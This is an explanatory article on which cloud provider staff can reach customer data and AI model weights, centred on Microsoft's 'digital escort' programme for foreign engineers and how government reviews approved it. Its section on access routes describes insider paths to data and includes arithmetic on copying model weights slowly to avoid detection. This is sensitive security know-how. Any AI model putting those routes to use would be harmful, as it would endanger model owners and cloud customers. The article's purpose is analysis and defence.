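# Cloud provider staff with privileged access, and the use of foreign-national support engineers

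## Which people at a cloud provider can reach a customer's data or AI models?

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over a network. A customer, such as a bank, a ministry or a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI), keeps its programs and files on machines that belong to a provider, most often Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google. Some of the people who look after those machines have privileged access, which means they can administer a system and so can often read or change what other people keep on it. The provider's staff here means its own engineers, support workers and hardware technicians, as well as its subcontractors' workers.

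The subject drew wide attention in July 2025, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft engineers in China helped maintain US Defense Department cloud systems by dictating commands to American "digital escorts". It also matters to AI developers, whose most valuable asset is often their model weights. These are files of the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

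Most provider staff have no reason to read customer data, but many could gain access to it. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which authorises cloud services for the US Defense Department, writes in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) that a provider's staff normally lack approval to see customer data but "can potentially gain access to the information through their duties". How easily they can do so depends on which part of the service they work on and how the provider built it.

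### The layers of a cloud service

A cloud service is a stack, and different people tend each level of it.

| Layer | What it is | Who works on it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's software | Applications, databases and AI models | The customer's own staff; the provider's support engineers when the customer asks for help |
| Control plane | The provider's systems for creating, updating and managing customers' machines | Reliability engineers, developers, some support engineers |
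| Hypervisor | Software that divides one physical server into several virtual ones | Developers, reliability engineers |
| Firmware | Low-level software inside the hardware that starts the machine and runs its parts | Developers at the provider and at component makers |
| Hardware | Servers, AI chips, drives, network equipment | Hardware technicians, including subcontractors' |
| Building | Space, power, cooling, locks | Guards, cleaners, electricians, sometimes a landlord's staff |

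A hypervisor lets one physical server (the host) run several virtual machines (the guests), each of which behaves like a separate computer, so that unrelated customers can rent space on the same equipment. The hypervisor itself is fairly simple software, according to AWS's *Traditional virtualization primer*, but it usually relies on a full operating system beside it to control the disks and network cards, and that operating system has special privileges. In the early generations of EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, it was Amazon's own Linux system.

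The customer controls little of this. AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that, in its European cloud, AWS guards the buildings and manages the servers' own operating systems and virtualisation software, while the customer builds secure applications on top. An AI company that rents virtual machines on these terms controls only the first row of the table and has to trust other people with the rest.

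Job titles vary, but there are four main roles. Reliability engineers keep services running and answer alarms. Support engineers answer customers' requests for help. Developers write the provider's software and ship updates to it. Technicians install, repair and replace equipment. Google divides the work of its own subsidiaries in much the same way and states which jobs may involve customer data. It says that data centre operations do not require access to that data, whereas software maintenance and technical support may require "limited, authorized access". The roles of developer and operator can overlap. At Microsoft, for example, developers and operations staff work together on the same services.

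Many of these people work for outside companies rather than the cloud provider. Microsoft (2025) listed 34 firms that supplied contract staff to help run its online services. Eight of them handled only pseudonymised identifiers, codes that stand in for a person's name. Workers from the other 26 might process customer data, and one of those firms, Shanghai Wicresoft, has its headquarters in China. Microsoft says the data stay on its systems and under its supervision. Google keeps some servers in data centres that other companies run, where it adds its own cameras, metal detectors and biometric checks to the operator's security. DISA applies its rules to subcontractors who maintain systems and to janitors. A cleaner who enters a server room that holds sensitive Defense Department data needs either a background investigation or an escort.

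### Routes to the data

The most direct route is to log in to the host as an administrator. This gives an engineer control of the server that runs the customers' virtual machines, and the engineer may not need a password to any of them. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a discussion of how companies run large language models on rented infrastructure, counts platform administrators with root privileges (unrestricted control of a machine) among the threats, because they can inspect raw memory and extract prompts or model weights. This is not evidence that anyone has done so. Microsoft has a policy that its support staff hold no accounts on customers' virtual machines. The policy is sensible, but it would not by itself stop someone who already controlled the host.

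AWS says it has removed this route. According to the company, nobody can log in to a host that runs on its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its current virtual machines. It also says nobody can read a virtual machine's memory or the customer's encrypted storage. AWSInsider (2024) quoted AWS as making the same claim about data that customers send to AI chips. Because of this design, AWS engineers cannot examine a subtle fault in place and have to reproduce it on separate equipment with the customer's help. If the claim holds, a reliability engineer at AWS can reach much less than one at a provider that allows host logins.

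Other routes to the data don't require logging in to the host. Providers encrypt the files they store, and a key service, which holds the encryption keys, decrypts them for authorised programs. Microsoft and Google manage these keys themselves unless the customer chooses otherwise. Someone who could get the key service to accept a request, perhaps by impersonating an authorised program, could read the files without breaking the encryption.

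Developers can reach customer data less conspicuously, through the code they write. The provider supplies the software for hosts, firmware and control planes, sometimes updating thousands of machines at once, and a few malicious lines in an update could make those machines copy data out for the developer. Google evidently considers this realistic. Before new software runs on its systems, an automatic check confirms that it comes from reviewed source code, and one stated purpose of the check is to limit what an insider could slip in. The update route also bears on AWS's claim about Nitro, which concerns operators, because developers still have to write the software that keeps operators out.

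Engineers who study diagnostic files can also see customer data without breaking any rule. When a program crashes, the system may save a copy of its memory for engineers to examine, and this copy can contain whatever the program was handling at that moment, including passwords, keys or pieces of a model. Logs pose a similar but smaller risk, as do files that customers attach to support requests.

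Technicians have physical access to the equipment. Stealing a drive is the obvious theft but probably the least rewarding, since Microsoft encrypts everything on its storage devices with keys that its technicians do not have. A more capable intruder would instead intercept data moving inside the server. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to scramble the layout of weights in an AI chip's memory, describes an attacker who inserts a snooping device into the link between a server's processor and its AI chips, then reconstructs the model from the traffic. The attacker needs skill and time beside the server but does not need a password.

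Security engineers distinguish data at rest (on a drive), data in transit (crossing a network) and data in use (in memory while a program works on them). Encryption at rest scrambles what is on the drive, so it stops someone who steals the drive. But the system has to unscramble the data before a program can compute with them, because ordinary processors cannot do useful arithmetic on encrypted numbers. An AI model needs its weights every time it answers a question, so on an ordinary server they sit readable in the chip's memory for as long as the model is in service. Encryption at rest therefore does not stop someone who can read that memory, or who requests the file through the normal channels with valid permission.

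Data in transit need their own encryption, which is not always applied. Google said in June 2024 that it encrypted traffic between workloads on its infrastructure but exempted some high-performance workloads whose traffic stayed within the physical security of a single site. It did not name those workloads, though traffic among AI chips would be an obvious candidate. A newer family of defences, confidential computing, protects data in use. AWS defines it as the use of specialised hardware and firmware to protect code and data during processing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, stresses that for AI this protection has to cover the weights after they load into the chip's memory, as well as the server around the chip.

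### Why model weights are easy to carry

A large model can cost a fortune to train and still fit on a portable drive. Take a model with one trillion parameters (a parameter is a single learned number) and suppose that each takes up one byte, a common degree of compression. The weights then come to 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte. A byte is eight bits, so a thief has to move 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits, or 10¹⁰ bits, per second, this takes

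8 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds,

a little over 13 minutes. At two bytes per parameter the copy takes about 27 minutes. At half a byte, which is heavier compression, it takes under seven.

These figures assume that the thief gets the whole link and that nobody intervenes. Sending a terabyte out of the building all at once might well set off an alarm. But an insider could send the same file over 30 days at about 3 megabits per second, less than many video streams use, which is much harder to notice in a data centre. To run the model at full speed, the thief would still need a terabyte or so of fast memory and software that fits the model's design, but could buy these later because the weights would still work. A spy may have to keep returning for a customer database, since a stolen copy starts to go out of date at once, but would need to copy the weights only once.

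### Why support teams are spread around the world

Large cloud providers give this access to many people in many places, despite its sensitivity. The first reason is that they offer support at all hours. Covering one seat for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people working about 40 hours each, even before holidays and illness, and if they are all in one place, some must work through the night. Teams in several time zones can hand the work on at the end of each day, so nobody has to work nights. Microsoft's *Access your data on your terms* promises operations and support staff around the clock and around the globe, and the company's security responders use this "follow-the-sun" model.

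Expertise is the second reason. Microsoft argues in *Continuing data transfers that apply to all EU Data Boundary Services*, a notice about data that leave the European Union or that staff view from outside it, that its threat analysts have knowledge of particular attackers that it cannot simply replicate in other regions. Similarly, a fault in an obscure piece of software may require one of the few people who understand it, wherever they live. Microsoft also cites cost, saying that it uses outside suppliers to provide "timely and cost-effective services across geographies". These are the companies' own explanations, and they fit some jobs better than others. Rare knowledge of a hostile state's hackers is a good reason to call someone on another continent, but wages and time zones are more likely to be the reason for using staff abroad for routine maintenance.

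The resulting workforce is spread across many countries. Accenture, one of the outside firms that answer support requests for Google, does so from ten countries, including India, Mexico and Romania. Before the 2025 controversy, Microsoft listed more than 110 countries and territories, including China, where its own employees might need limited remote access to customer or personal data. It also listed 57, again including China, where contract staff might need such access.

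Choosing where data is stored does not determine who can see it. Microsoft says that data stays in the region the customer selects, but that staff elsewhere may view it remotely. European privacy law treats this remote viewing as a transfer of data, even though the files do not move.

### Citizenship, location and clearance

Arguments about provider staff often confuse citizenship, work location and government vetting. A foreign national is someone who is not a citizen of the country whose rules apply, even if they live there. Foreign-based staff work outside that country and may or may not be its citizens. A security clearance is a government's formal decision, after an investigation, that a person may see classified information.

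An Indian citizen with permanent residence in the United States who works in Virginia is a foreign national but is not foreign-based. US export law also counts that engineer as a "US person", a category that includes citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. An American who works from Shanghai is foreign-based but is not a foreign national. Neither engineer necessarily has a security clearance, and most Americans in the United States don't have one either.

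DISA treats citizenship, vetting and location separately. Its rules grade cloud data by Impact Level, where levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive unclassified data and level 6 covers data up to Secret. At levels 4 and 5, staff with access must be US citizens, US nationals or US persons, so the engineer in Virginia could qualify. At level 6, they must be US citizens. Level 4 also requires at least a Tier 2 background investigation, a moderate check that is not a clearance, while level 6 requires at least a Secret clearance. DISA requires the data to be in a facility under the exclusive legal jurisdiction of the United States, but that rule does not determine where the engineer must be.

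The people who run AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, a separate service for customers who want European control, must live in the European Union and work from there. AWS is also gradually moving to a workforce of EU citizens, because it says operators should have "enduring ties to the EU". A Brazilian engineer who has lived and worked in Berlin for ten years meets the current rules but would not meet a citizenship requirement.

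## How did Microsoft's digital escort arrangement work?

A digital escort is a screened person who enters commands into a restricted computer system on the instructions of an engineer who is not allowed to access it. For nearly a decade, Microsoft used escorts so that its engineers abroad, including some in China, could help maintain cloud systems that held US military data. The main account, Dudley and Burke's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (ProPublica, 15 July 2025), draws on interviews with a working escort, people who helped set up the arrangement and a former contractor who tried to report it. Some spoke anonymously, and parts of the account rest on one person's word. Microsoft has confirmed that the arrangement existed and has defended it.

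### Why Microsoft chose escorts

Federal departments used to keep their data on their own servers, maintained by their own IT workers. Moving to the cloud gave that work to a company's employees, and officials wanted to know who those employees would be. In 2011, the government set up the FedRAMP programme to assess the security of cloud services sold to federal agencies. The programme required providers to explain how they would screen staff who worked with sensitive federal data. The Defense Department also required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents.

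This was awkward for Microsoft, which had large engineering operations in India, China and the European Union. It assigned Indy Crowley, a senior programme manager, to reassure officials. Crowley told Dudley and Burke he had argued to FedRAMP's leaders that the global workforce added little risk. He once asked a FedRAMP official whether only US citizens had written the code in products the government bought from other companies, such as IBM. The official could not say for certain, and Crowley saw no reason to treat the cloud differently.

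The question was reasonable, because a foreign developer can put malicious code into any product. But a company can review and test a product before it ships, while a command entered into a live system takes effect immediately.

Defense officials made more demands than Crowley's other prospective customers and suggested that Microsoft hire US citizens to maintain the federal cloud. Crowley said this was out of the question because the extra labour costs would have made the cloud too expensive for the government. He called escorts "the path of least resistance". Microsoft did not answer questions about his account.

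The cost of the alternative is hard to judge without figures. Google told ProPublica in July 2025 that its public-sector business had no escort programme, and that the staff who supported its sensitive systems met the government's location, citizenship and clearance requirements. If so, at least one large competitor found a way to pay for such staff, though perhaps for a smaller volume of government work. According to Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who said he had helped develop the escort idea from the start, escorts allowed the company to "go to market faster". Microsoft was competing for large federal contracts at the time, so speed probably mattered at least as much as cost.

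Microsoft also set out its reasoning in a patent it applied for in November 2015, *Incident management to maintain control of restricted data in cloud computing environments*. The inventors include Nair and Tom Keane, who ran Azure, the company's cloud platform. They wrote that a restricted cloud might have too few screened operators, with too little expertise, to deal with every fault. They proposed several ways for unscreened engineers to help and ranked them by security. Automatic repairs and remote operations came first, because the engineer never enters the system, followed by temporary, limited access. Escort sessions "likely provide the lowest level of data security", since the engineer works with the escort's full access and may glimpse restricted data before the escort can end the session.

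Microsoft therefore knew from the beginning that escorting was the weakest of these methods. Using it could still be rational, because the inventors expected a provider to combine the methods, and an unfamiliar fault may need an expert who can try one thing after another. The shortage of expertise among screened staff, which later caused so much alarm, was the original reason for having escorts.

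### The first objections

A former Microsoft employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy opposed the plan before it began. The former employee told Dudley and Burke that the idea had seemed too risky, but that Keane and Crowley dismissed the concern. The former employee also said that Keane liked the plan because it would let the business grow, and that colleagues who stood in the way of that growth did not last at the company. Crowley did not recall the discussion, and Keane did not respond to the reporters.

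Microsoft put the plan into practice around 2016, when it engaged contacts at the defence company Lockheed Martin to hire escorts. A project manager on that contract was also sceptical and told a counterpart at Microsoft so. The manager worried that the pay, which Microsoft had set fairly low, would not attract people with the "right eyes" for the job.

### A session, step by step

Accounts of the procedure come mainly from the working escort, who was employed by a subcontractor called Insight Global, and from the companies' own statements. Together they give roughly this sequence:

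1. A cloud service that the Defense Department uses develops a fault or needs a change. Someone may have to install an update, alter a firewall (which controls what traffic may enter a network) or search the system's logs for the cause of a problem.
2. A Microsoft engineer who knows that service, and who may be in China, files a ticket asking for the work. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had an internal review process, Lockbox, to check whether a request was safe.
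3. The engineer and an escort in the United States meet on Teams, Microsoft's program for chat and video calls. The engineer describes the job, sometimes only briefly.
4. The engineer writes the necessary commands and sends them to the escort.
5. The escort copies the commands and pastes them into the defence cloud, usually after little inspection.
6. If the escort suspects something malicious, he or she ends the session and files an incident report.

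A Microsoft patent describes a setup that gives the engineer more direct access to the system. The escort logs in, and then both people see the same screen and can use the mouse and keyboard. It is unclear whether Microsoft ran defence sessions this way. One escort described copying and pasting instead, and Microsoft and DISA both said the foreign engineers had no direct access.

These sessions were routine. Insight Global's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of requests a month from Microsoft staff in China alone. The escort described a similar rate, dozens of tickets a week from China. That is only a handful a month for each escort, not counting any requests from engineers in other countries. The escort said the tasks varied so widely that it was hard to learn on the job.

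### The escorts and the data

Microsoft hired most escorts through staffing companies. Dudley and Burke identified two, Insight Global and ASM Research, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. An Insight Global advertisement offered $18 to $28 an hour, or about $37,000 to $58,000 a year for full-time work. The main requirement was a Secret clearance, and technical skills were "highly preferred" or "nice to have".

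Former soldiers suited these terms because many already held a security clearance, which saves an employer much of the trouble of getting one. ProPublica said in a July 2026 podcast about the investigation that Burke had searched LinkedIn for people who had done this work or been employed by Insight Global. She found more than 100, most of whom had recently left the military. LinkedIn profiles are a rough guide to a workforce, but these were consistent with what the escort told Dudley and Burke about colleagues: "People are getting these jobs because they are cleared, not because they're software engineers."

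The data within the engineers' reach was at the Defense Department's Impact Levels 4 and 5, the most sensitive category below classified data. These levels include material that directly supports military operations. The government says, in a description quoted by ProPublica, that losing such information could have a "severe or catastrophic" effect. DISA confirmed that it allowed escorts "in select unclassified environments", so there is no reason to think that engineers in China worked on the department's classified clouds.

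### What an escort could and could not stop

Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, gave an example of its weakness. If an engineer asked an escort to run a script called "fix_servers.sh" and it did something malicious, he said, the escort would have no idea. A script is a file of commands that a computer carries out in order, and its author can give it any name.

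For example, an engineer could send a 60-line script to restart a program that has stopped on 40 servers, and one line could also install an outsider's login key. The escort would run the script, the program would start working again, and the engineer would close the ticket. To catch the extra line, the escort would have to read the whole script and know that restarting this program never requires a new key. Even that might not be enough, because a script can download a second program whose contents do not appear in the script.

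Microsoft's main assurance was that its global workers "have no direct access to customer data or customer systems". In this example the assurance would be true, because the engineer has no account on the defence system and never connects to it. But a command has the same effect whoever wrote it, and the computer checks only whether the account that issues it has permission. The escort's account has that permission, so the engineer's command runs even though the escort doesn't understand what it is for.

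Escorts were much better able to control what an engineer saw than to judge what a command would do to a complicated system. Erickson described them as "somewhat technically proficient" and said they were mainly there to stop engineers from viewing passwords, customer data or personal information, whether by accident or on purpose. A person with modest skills can do some of that, for example by declining to share a page of names and addresses. But Erickson said that when a fault lay deep in the cloud service, only the Microsoft staff who worked on that service would know how to fix it. So only they, or people with similar knowledge, could reliably tell a repair from sabotage.

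For on-site maintenance, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets technical standards for federal agencies, had already recommended that anyone escorting an uncleared or foreign technician be fully cleared and "technically qualified". Microsoft required its escorts to be cleared but was much less strict about their technical skills. Those skills matter more in the cloud, where the escort sees only text, than in an office, where the escort can at least see a technician open the wrong cabinet.

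### Later warnings

The Insight Global escort said they had raised this gap with Microsoft repeatedly over several years, most recently in April 2025, and also with Insight Global's lawyers. Microsoft thanked the escort each time, and Insight Global said it would consider the concerns. Neither company answered the reporters' questions about this account, and it is unclear whether either acted on the warnings.

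Tom Schiller, a software developer who had briefly worked for Insight Global, also warned the government in 2024, a year before the article appeared. He contacted a Defense Department hotline and wrote to several members of Congress. His complaint went to DISA's inspector general, whose office interviewed him under oath and, he said, three other people connected with the company. The office closed the case that August because it considered the matter one for DISA's management, and passed the information to them. Yet when Dudley asked DISA about escorts in 2025, a press officer who had contacted more than three dozen colleagues told her that "literally no one seems to know anything about this".

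Schiller believed that Microsoft was collaborating with the Chinese government and called the arrangement a "CYBER 9-11". ProPublica found no proof of such collaboration. But his description of how escorting worked was accurate, and an official could have confirmed it by asking Microsoft where its engineers were.

### The case for the defence

Microsoft said it followed the government's requirements and had described escorts in the security documents that officials approved. It also said escorts received training in protecting sensitive data, preventing harm and using the specific commands they would need. According to Nair, they completed this training before they touched any live system. Insight Global said it assessed every candidate's technical ability at interview and that a clearance was only "one piece of the puzzle". The working escort said the training fell far short of closing the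 skills gap. Both sides may be right, since a course can teach escorts which data to hide and which commands are forbidden without teaching them to review an expert's code.

Nair emphasized the other safeguards more, especially audit logs, which record activity on a system and could alert Microsoft or the government to a problem. "Because these controls are stringent, residual risk is minimal," he told Dudley and Burke. Microsoft said it also used automated code reviews to catch vulnerabilities and assumed that anyone with access to a live system could be a risk, wherever they worked.

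Logs are a safeguard because they discourage misconduct and help investigators trace what happened. But someone with the right knowledge has to read them, preferably before the damage is done. The escort thought that a malicious update would "absolutely" be discovered eventually, but had "no idea" whether this would happen in time. Late detection may not matter much to a thief who has already copied a file. Automated review could catch problems sooner if it covered the commands that escorts pasted, but Microsoft's statement referred only to code. On this evidence, Nair went too far in calling the remaining risk "minimal". Nobody outside Microsoft can judge that risk without knowing which commands the company checked, and how quickly.

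DISA defended the arrangement by saying that experts under escort only "offer guidance and recommendations to authorized administrators who perform tasks". That safeguard depends on the administrators being able to judge the recommendations. By the escort's account they mostly could not, so the recommendations were in effect instructions.

Erickson objected to the premise that engineers in China deserved more suspicion than anyone else, saying he had no reason to distrust a colleague "just based on their country of origin". But Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, said that a Chinese citizen or company would find it difficult to resist a direct request from the security services. Even an entirely honest engineer could face that pressure. David Mihelcic, a former chief technology officer of DISA, went further and said that the person being escorted was "probably" in Chinese intelligence.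 He gave no evidence for this, and it is a poor description of a large commercial workforce. Even without that claim, the risk Daum described meant that the escort had to be able to catch a bad command.

### Civilian agencies

Microsoft announced on 18 July 2025, three days after the article, that engineering teams in China would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud. The department and Congress later wrote their own bans. Microsoft's announcement left out engineers in India, the European Union and elsewhere, who had also worked on defence systems, according to ProPublica's *Pentagon Warns Microsoft* (2025). The company would not say who would replace the teams in China or whether escorting would continue.

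The arrangement also affected customers outside the Defense Department. The following week, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used staff in China for years to maintain its Government Community Cloud, a service for sensitive but unclassified federal information. Parts of the Justice, Treasury, Commerce and Education departments used it, as did parts of the Environmental Protection Agency. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division had used it to support its criminal and civil investigations. Microsoft confirmed that US-based escorts also supervised the foreign engineers working on this cloud.

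FedRAMP had approved the service for "moderate" impact data, whose loss would seriously harm an agency or individuals. This data is less sensitive than the defence data, but a foreign government could still make much use of it. An antitrust file, for example, may contain a company's confidential plans. Rex Booth, a former federal cybersecurity official, noted that AI can now analyse large amounts of unclassified data quickly and find things that no single document reveals. Harry Coker, once a senior executive at the CIA and the National Security Agency, thought spies could also use what they learned from the service to reach more sensitive systems.

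Microsoft said it was taking "similar steps" for these customers as for the Defense Department, but did not explain what they were. Among its competitors, AWS said it used no personnel in China to support federal contracts, and Oracle said it used no Chinese support for federal customers. Both statements are narrower than Google's, because neither company ruled out using engineers in other countries or escorts.

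### SharePoint

In August 2025, ProPublica reported that a team in China also maintained SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Chinese state-sponsored hackers had just used flaws in SharePoint to break into hundreds of companies and government agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons. Screenshots of Microsoft's internal work-tracking system showed employees in China fixing bugs in the version that the hackers had attacked.

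Nobody has shown that this team had anything to do with the attack. Microsoft said that an engineer in the United States supervised the team, that managers reviewed its code, and that the company was already moving the work elsewhere. Outsiders regularly find flaws in software of this size without inside help. Microsoft's first fix, released on 8 July, also failed to keep the hackers out, but that could have happened without sabotage.

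Unlike the escorted engineers, the Chinese SharePoint team wrote changes to software that customers installed themselves. The affected version runs on customers' own computers, so there was no provider's cloud in which an escort would paste commands. Crowley had a similar situation in mind when he asked about IBM's code. Rules that cover only who may log in are limited because a customer could exclude every foreign engineer from its systems and still run software those engineers had written.

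### Evidence of harm

No one has publicly shown that an engineer stole data or planted malicious code through an escort. The possibility came up in connection with a 2023 breach in which Chinese hackers took about 60,000 State Department emails from Microsoft's systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that has since been disbanded, blamed security lapses at Microsoft and did not mention escorts in its report. Coker and John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Defense Department, both sat on the board, and neither could remember it discussing escorts. The board seems never to have considered the escort system, so its report did not clear it.

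The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because a harmful command sent through an escort would have come from an authorised account during ordinary maintenance and might not have stood out. To find one afterwards, someone would have to go through old sessions and work out what each command did. At 200 sessions a month, the engineers in China and a single subcontractor's escorts would have produced 2,400 in a year. Still, the opportunity to spy does not show that anyone did. When Coker said that he and his former colleagues "would love to have had access like that", he was explaining why a spy would want it, and did not know of any spy who had used it.

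The Defense Department has investigated the arrangement but has not published the results. In August 2025 the office of Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told ProPublica that a review of technology companies' foreign personnel was complete and had identified "possible actions", which it declined to describe. Later that month Hegseth announced a further investigation, partly to find out whether Microsoft's staff in China had "put anything in the code that we didn't know about". He also required an outside audit of the escort programme. The department said the auditors would examine the code and other submissions from Chinese nationals, at no cost to taxpayers.

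By the end of 2025 the department had stopped answering questions about either inquiry, as ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (2025) noted. In the July 2026 podcast, ProPublica said the Pentagon would not comment on whether its investigation had found anything. Congress had meanwhile asked for another investigation. In March 2026, the Department of War (the Defense Department's newer name) Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) opened an audit of access to the department's clouds by contractors in "countries of concern".

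## Why did government security reviews approve the arrangement?

The reviewers accepted a description of digital escorts that left out where the engineers were, and DISA's personnel rules contained very little about escorts. Microsoft mentioned escorted access in its security filings, an outside firm assessed its cloud, and FedRAMP and DISA both authorised it. Microsoft cited this formal approval as part of its defense of the practice, but the defense secretary and other officials reacted with shock when it became public.

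### The approval chain

The provider first writes a system security plan describing its controls, the individual safeguards that federal standards require, such as screening staff before giving them access. A third-party assessment organisation then checks the controls. The provider chooses and pays this firm, but an accreditation body and FedRAMP must already have approved it. Coalfire, one of these assessors, tests a service against the federal standard and sets out the risks and necessary repairs in a security assessment report. It sends the report to FedRAMP and the agency sponsoring the provider, and officials may ask follow-up questions. If FedRAMP authorises the service, other agencies can rely on that decision without repeating the review.

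The Defense Department adds further steps for sensitive data. Under the January 2025 edition of DISA's Security Requirements Guide, the same assessor checks the department's extra requirements. A DISA team then validates the assessor's report and assesses the overall risk. DISA's authorising official grants or refuses a provisional authorisation. Any part of the military that wants to use the service must also formally accept the risk to its own data.

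These checks all depend on the provider's description of itself. The assessor works from that description, and DISA's team works from the assessor's report, so a fact the provider omits can stay missing at every later stage unless somebody asks about it. Reviewers had many chances to ask, because Microsoft announced in June 2016 that FedRAMP had authorised it to handle some of the government's most sensitive data, and both FedRAMP and DISA require a new assessment every year. Microsoft told ProPublica that its filings had used similar wording about escorts for years.

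### What the rules said about staff

DISA's rule for Impact Levels 4 and 5 seems to allow no exceptions: "No Foreign persons may have such access." The sentence is in both DISA's *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2016) and the January 2025 guide, so the rule was in force for almost the entire time the escort arrangement existed.

DISA applied the rule to access to the systems that hold the data and to the data themselves. Microsoft and DISA both maintained that escorted engineers had no direct access to either, because someone else typed the commands. This is a narrow reading of "access". According to ProPublica, federal standards-setters recommended escorts for on-site maintenance to deny people without clearance or citizenship "visual and electronic access" to sensitive information. An engineer who uses a system's logs to find a fault will usually need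 to see some of them.

Even after the scandal, the department did not treat the ban as absolute. In August 2025 a spokesperson for the defense secretary's office told ProPublica that any process that broke the restrictions on foreigners posed an "unacceptable risk". The spokesperson added that escorted foreign engineers with "view-only" capabilities "may be deemed an acceptable risk" for infrastructure support, depending partly on their country of origin. Microsoft's sessions would not have fitted that condition well, since its foreign engineers wrote the commands.

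Other passages in the guide allowed a person with less vetting to work under someone with more. DISA let providers give a job a lower risk grade if the work was done "under technical review of a higher authority". At level 5, an administrator with temporary, limited rights to customer data needed only a Tier 2 investigation if the supervising administrator had passed the more demanding Tier 4. Escorting resembles these arrangements, but neither passage waived the ban on foreign persons. Both arrangements also depend on the supervisor being able to review the work, which Microsoft's escorts often could not do.

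DISA's personnel section mentions escorts only for people with no electronic access, such as janitors. It sets no standard for escorting someone who has electronic access. A Defense Department manual covers the experience, training and certification of people who do the department's cybersecurity work, but DISA exempted commercial providers below level 6 in both 2016 and 2025. It said that changing how a company with customers outside the department hires and trains people would be too complex. The provider still had to train its security staff, and assessors checked that it did, but reviewers had no specific DISA standard for judging whether an escort could read a script.

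DISA made other allowances for the way commercial providers work. In 2016 it let them use their own background checks for staff who worked on the hypervisor or anything beneath it, provided they showed that the checks were consistent with federal ones. Those staff could control every virtual machine running above. By 2025 the rules at level 5 distinguished staff by whether they had access to customer data. That year's guide also said the department was not enforcing one of its stricter login requirements on providers' administrators. Each concession probably made it easier for large companies to sell to the military. Together they left the ban on foreign persons as the main protection against a team in China, and Microsoft interpreted "access" in a way that meant the ban didn't apply to the escorted engineers.

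### The plan of 28 February 2025

Microsoft at first declined to reveal how it had described escorts to the government, saying that publication could create a security risk. ProPublica later obtained a plan dated 28 February 2025, about four weeks after DISA issued its guide. Microsoft discussed escorts about two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan, in several paragraphs headed "Escorted Access". It wrote that when "non-screened personnel" ask for access to Azure Government, its cloud for government customers, a screened operator who already has access escorts them.

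In the plan, Microsoft did not mention foreign engineers or its operations in China. It also did not say that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company. DISA required providers to disclose any other company's cloud service that they built on, but this requirement did not cover firms that supplied escorts.

Microsoft's sentence was true, but a reader could easily have taken "non-screened personnel" to mean something harmless, such as new employees in Seattle whose background checks had not come through. Still, DISA required background investigations at levels 4 and 5, so a reviewer had reason to ask who these unscreened people were and why they were requesting access at all.

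Microsoft also left foreign engineers out of the plan it gave the Justice Department for a different product, Government Community Cloud High (GCC High). The department's rule was broader than DISA's. Unless it granted a waiver, only US citizens could "access or assist in" the operation or maintenance of its systems. An engineer who dictates commands plainly assists, so the argument about direct access would not have helped Microsoft. A company spokesperson acknowledged the omission to ProPublica but said Microsoft had told Justice officials about the engineers before 2020. A Justice employee said officials learned of the arrangement from the news. If Microsoft did tell someone, later reviewers would not have found that information in the plan.

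### Who should have raised it?

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington national security research institute, mainly blamed inadequate disclosure. FDD's *Microsoft Omitted Key Details in DOD Security Filings on China-Related Program* (2025) called the description of escorting vague and argued that general categories such as "non-screened" had helped the practice gain approval. It also criticised DISA for accepting them. Former federal officials told ProPublica that the indirect wording probably contributed to the approval.

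FDD also hinted that Microsoft had hidden the practice on purpose. The evidence for this is mixed. The omission was convenient for Microsoft, and it is hard to believe that nobody at the company saw why a defence official might care about China. But Microsoft had not kept its global workforce secret. Crowley, the manager who dealt with officials in the early years, told ProPublica that the Defense Department had asked him who would be "behind the curtain" working on the cloud, so some officials knew enough to worry about the issue a decade ago. Microsoft did not comment on the omissions in the 2025 plan, but defended the escorted sessions as "tightly monitored".

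John Sherman, the former chief information officer of the Defense Department, thought the government had failed to ask "the perfect question". He wrote in a LinkedIn post that such a question "would've smoked out this crazy practice", though he also wanted Microsoft to admit it had been wrong. Sherman was too generous to the reviewers. It was fairly obvious to ask where the unscreened people worked, since DISA's own rules depended on who was a foreign person.

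DISA seems to have forgotten that it had approved the use of escorts. Its press officer could find nobody who knew about them, so Microsoft told Dudley to point the agency to the security plan, and she suggested searching it for the word "escort". A few days later, as she recalled in ProPublica's podcast, the agency acknowledged the practice. The press officer may not have reached the people who reviewed the plan, so someone at DISA may have understood it. Schiller's complaint had also gone to the agency's management six months before the date of the plan, but it is unclear whether the reviewers saw the complaint.

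### When reviewers did ask

ProPublica reported in March 2026 that FedRAMP reviewers assessing GCC High had asked a specific question for years, had not received a satisfactory answer, and had authorised the product anyway. This gives some reason to doubt that a better question would have stopped the arrangement, which is what Sherman's explanation implies.

Microsoft's GCC High is a group of Office services for highly sensitive unclassified data. The Justice Department approved it in early 2020, and FedRAMP began its own review that April. FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where the system encrypted and decrypted it. Microsoft said drawing these for every service was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with email. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where encryption and decryption took place.

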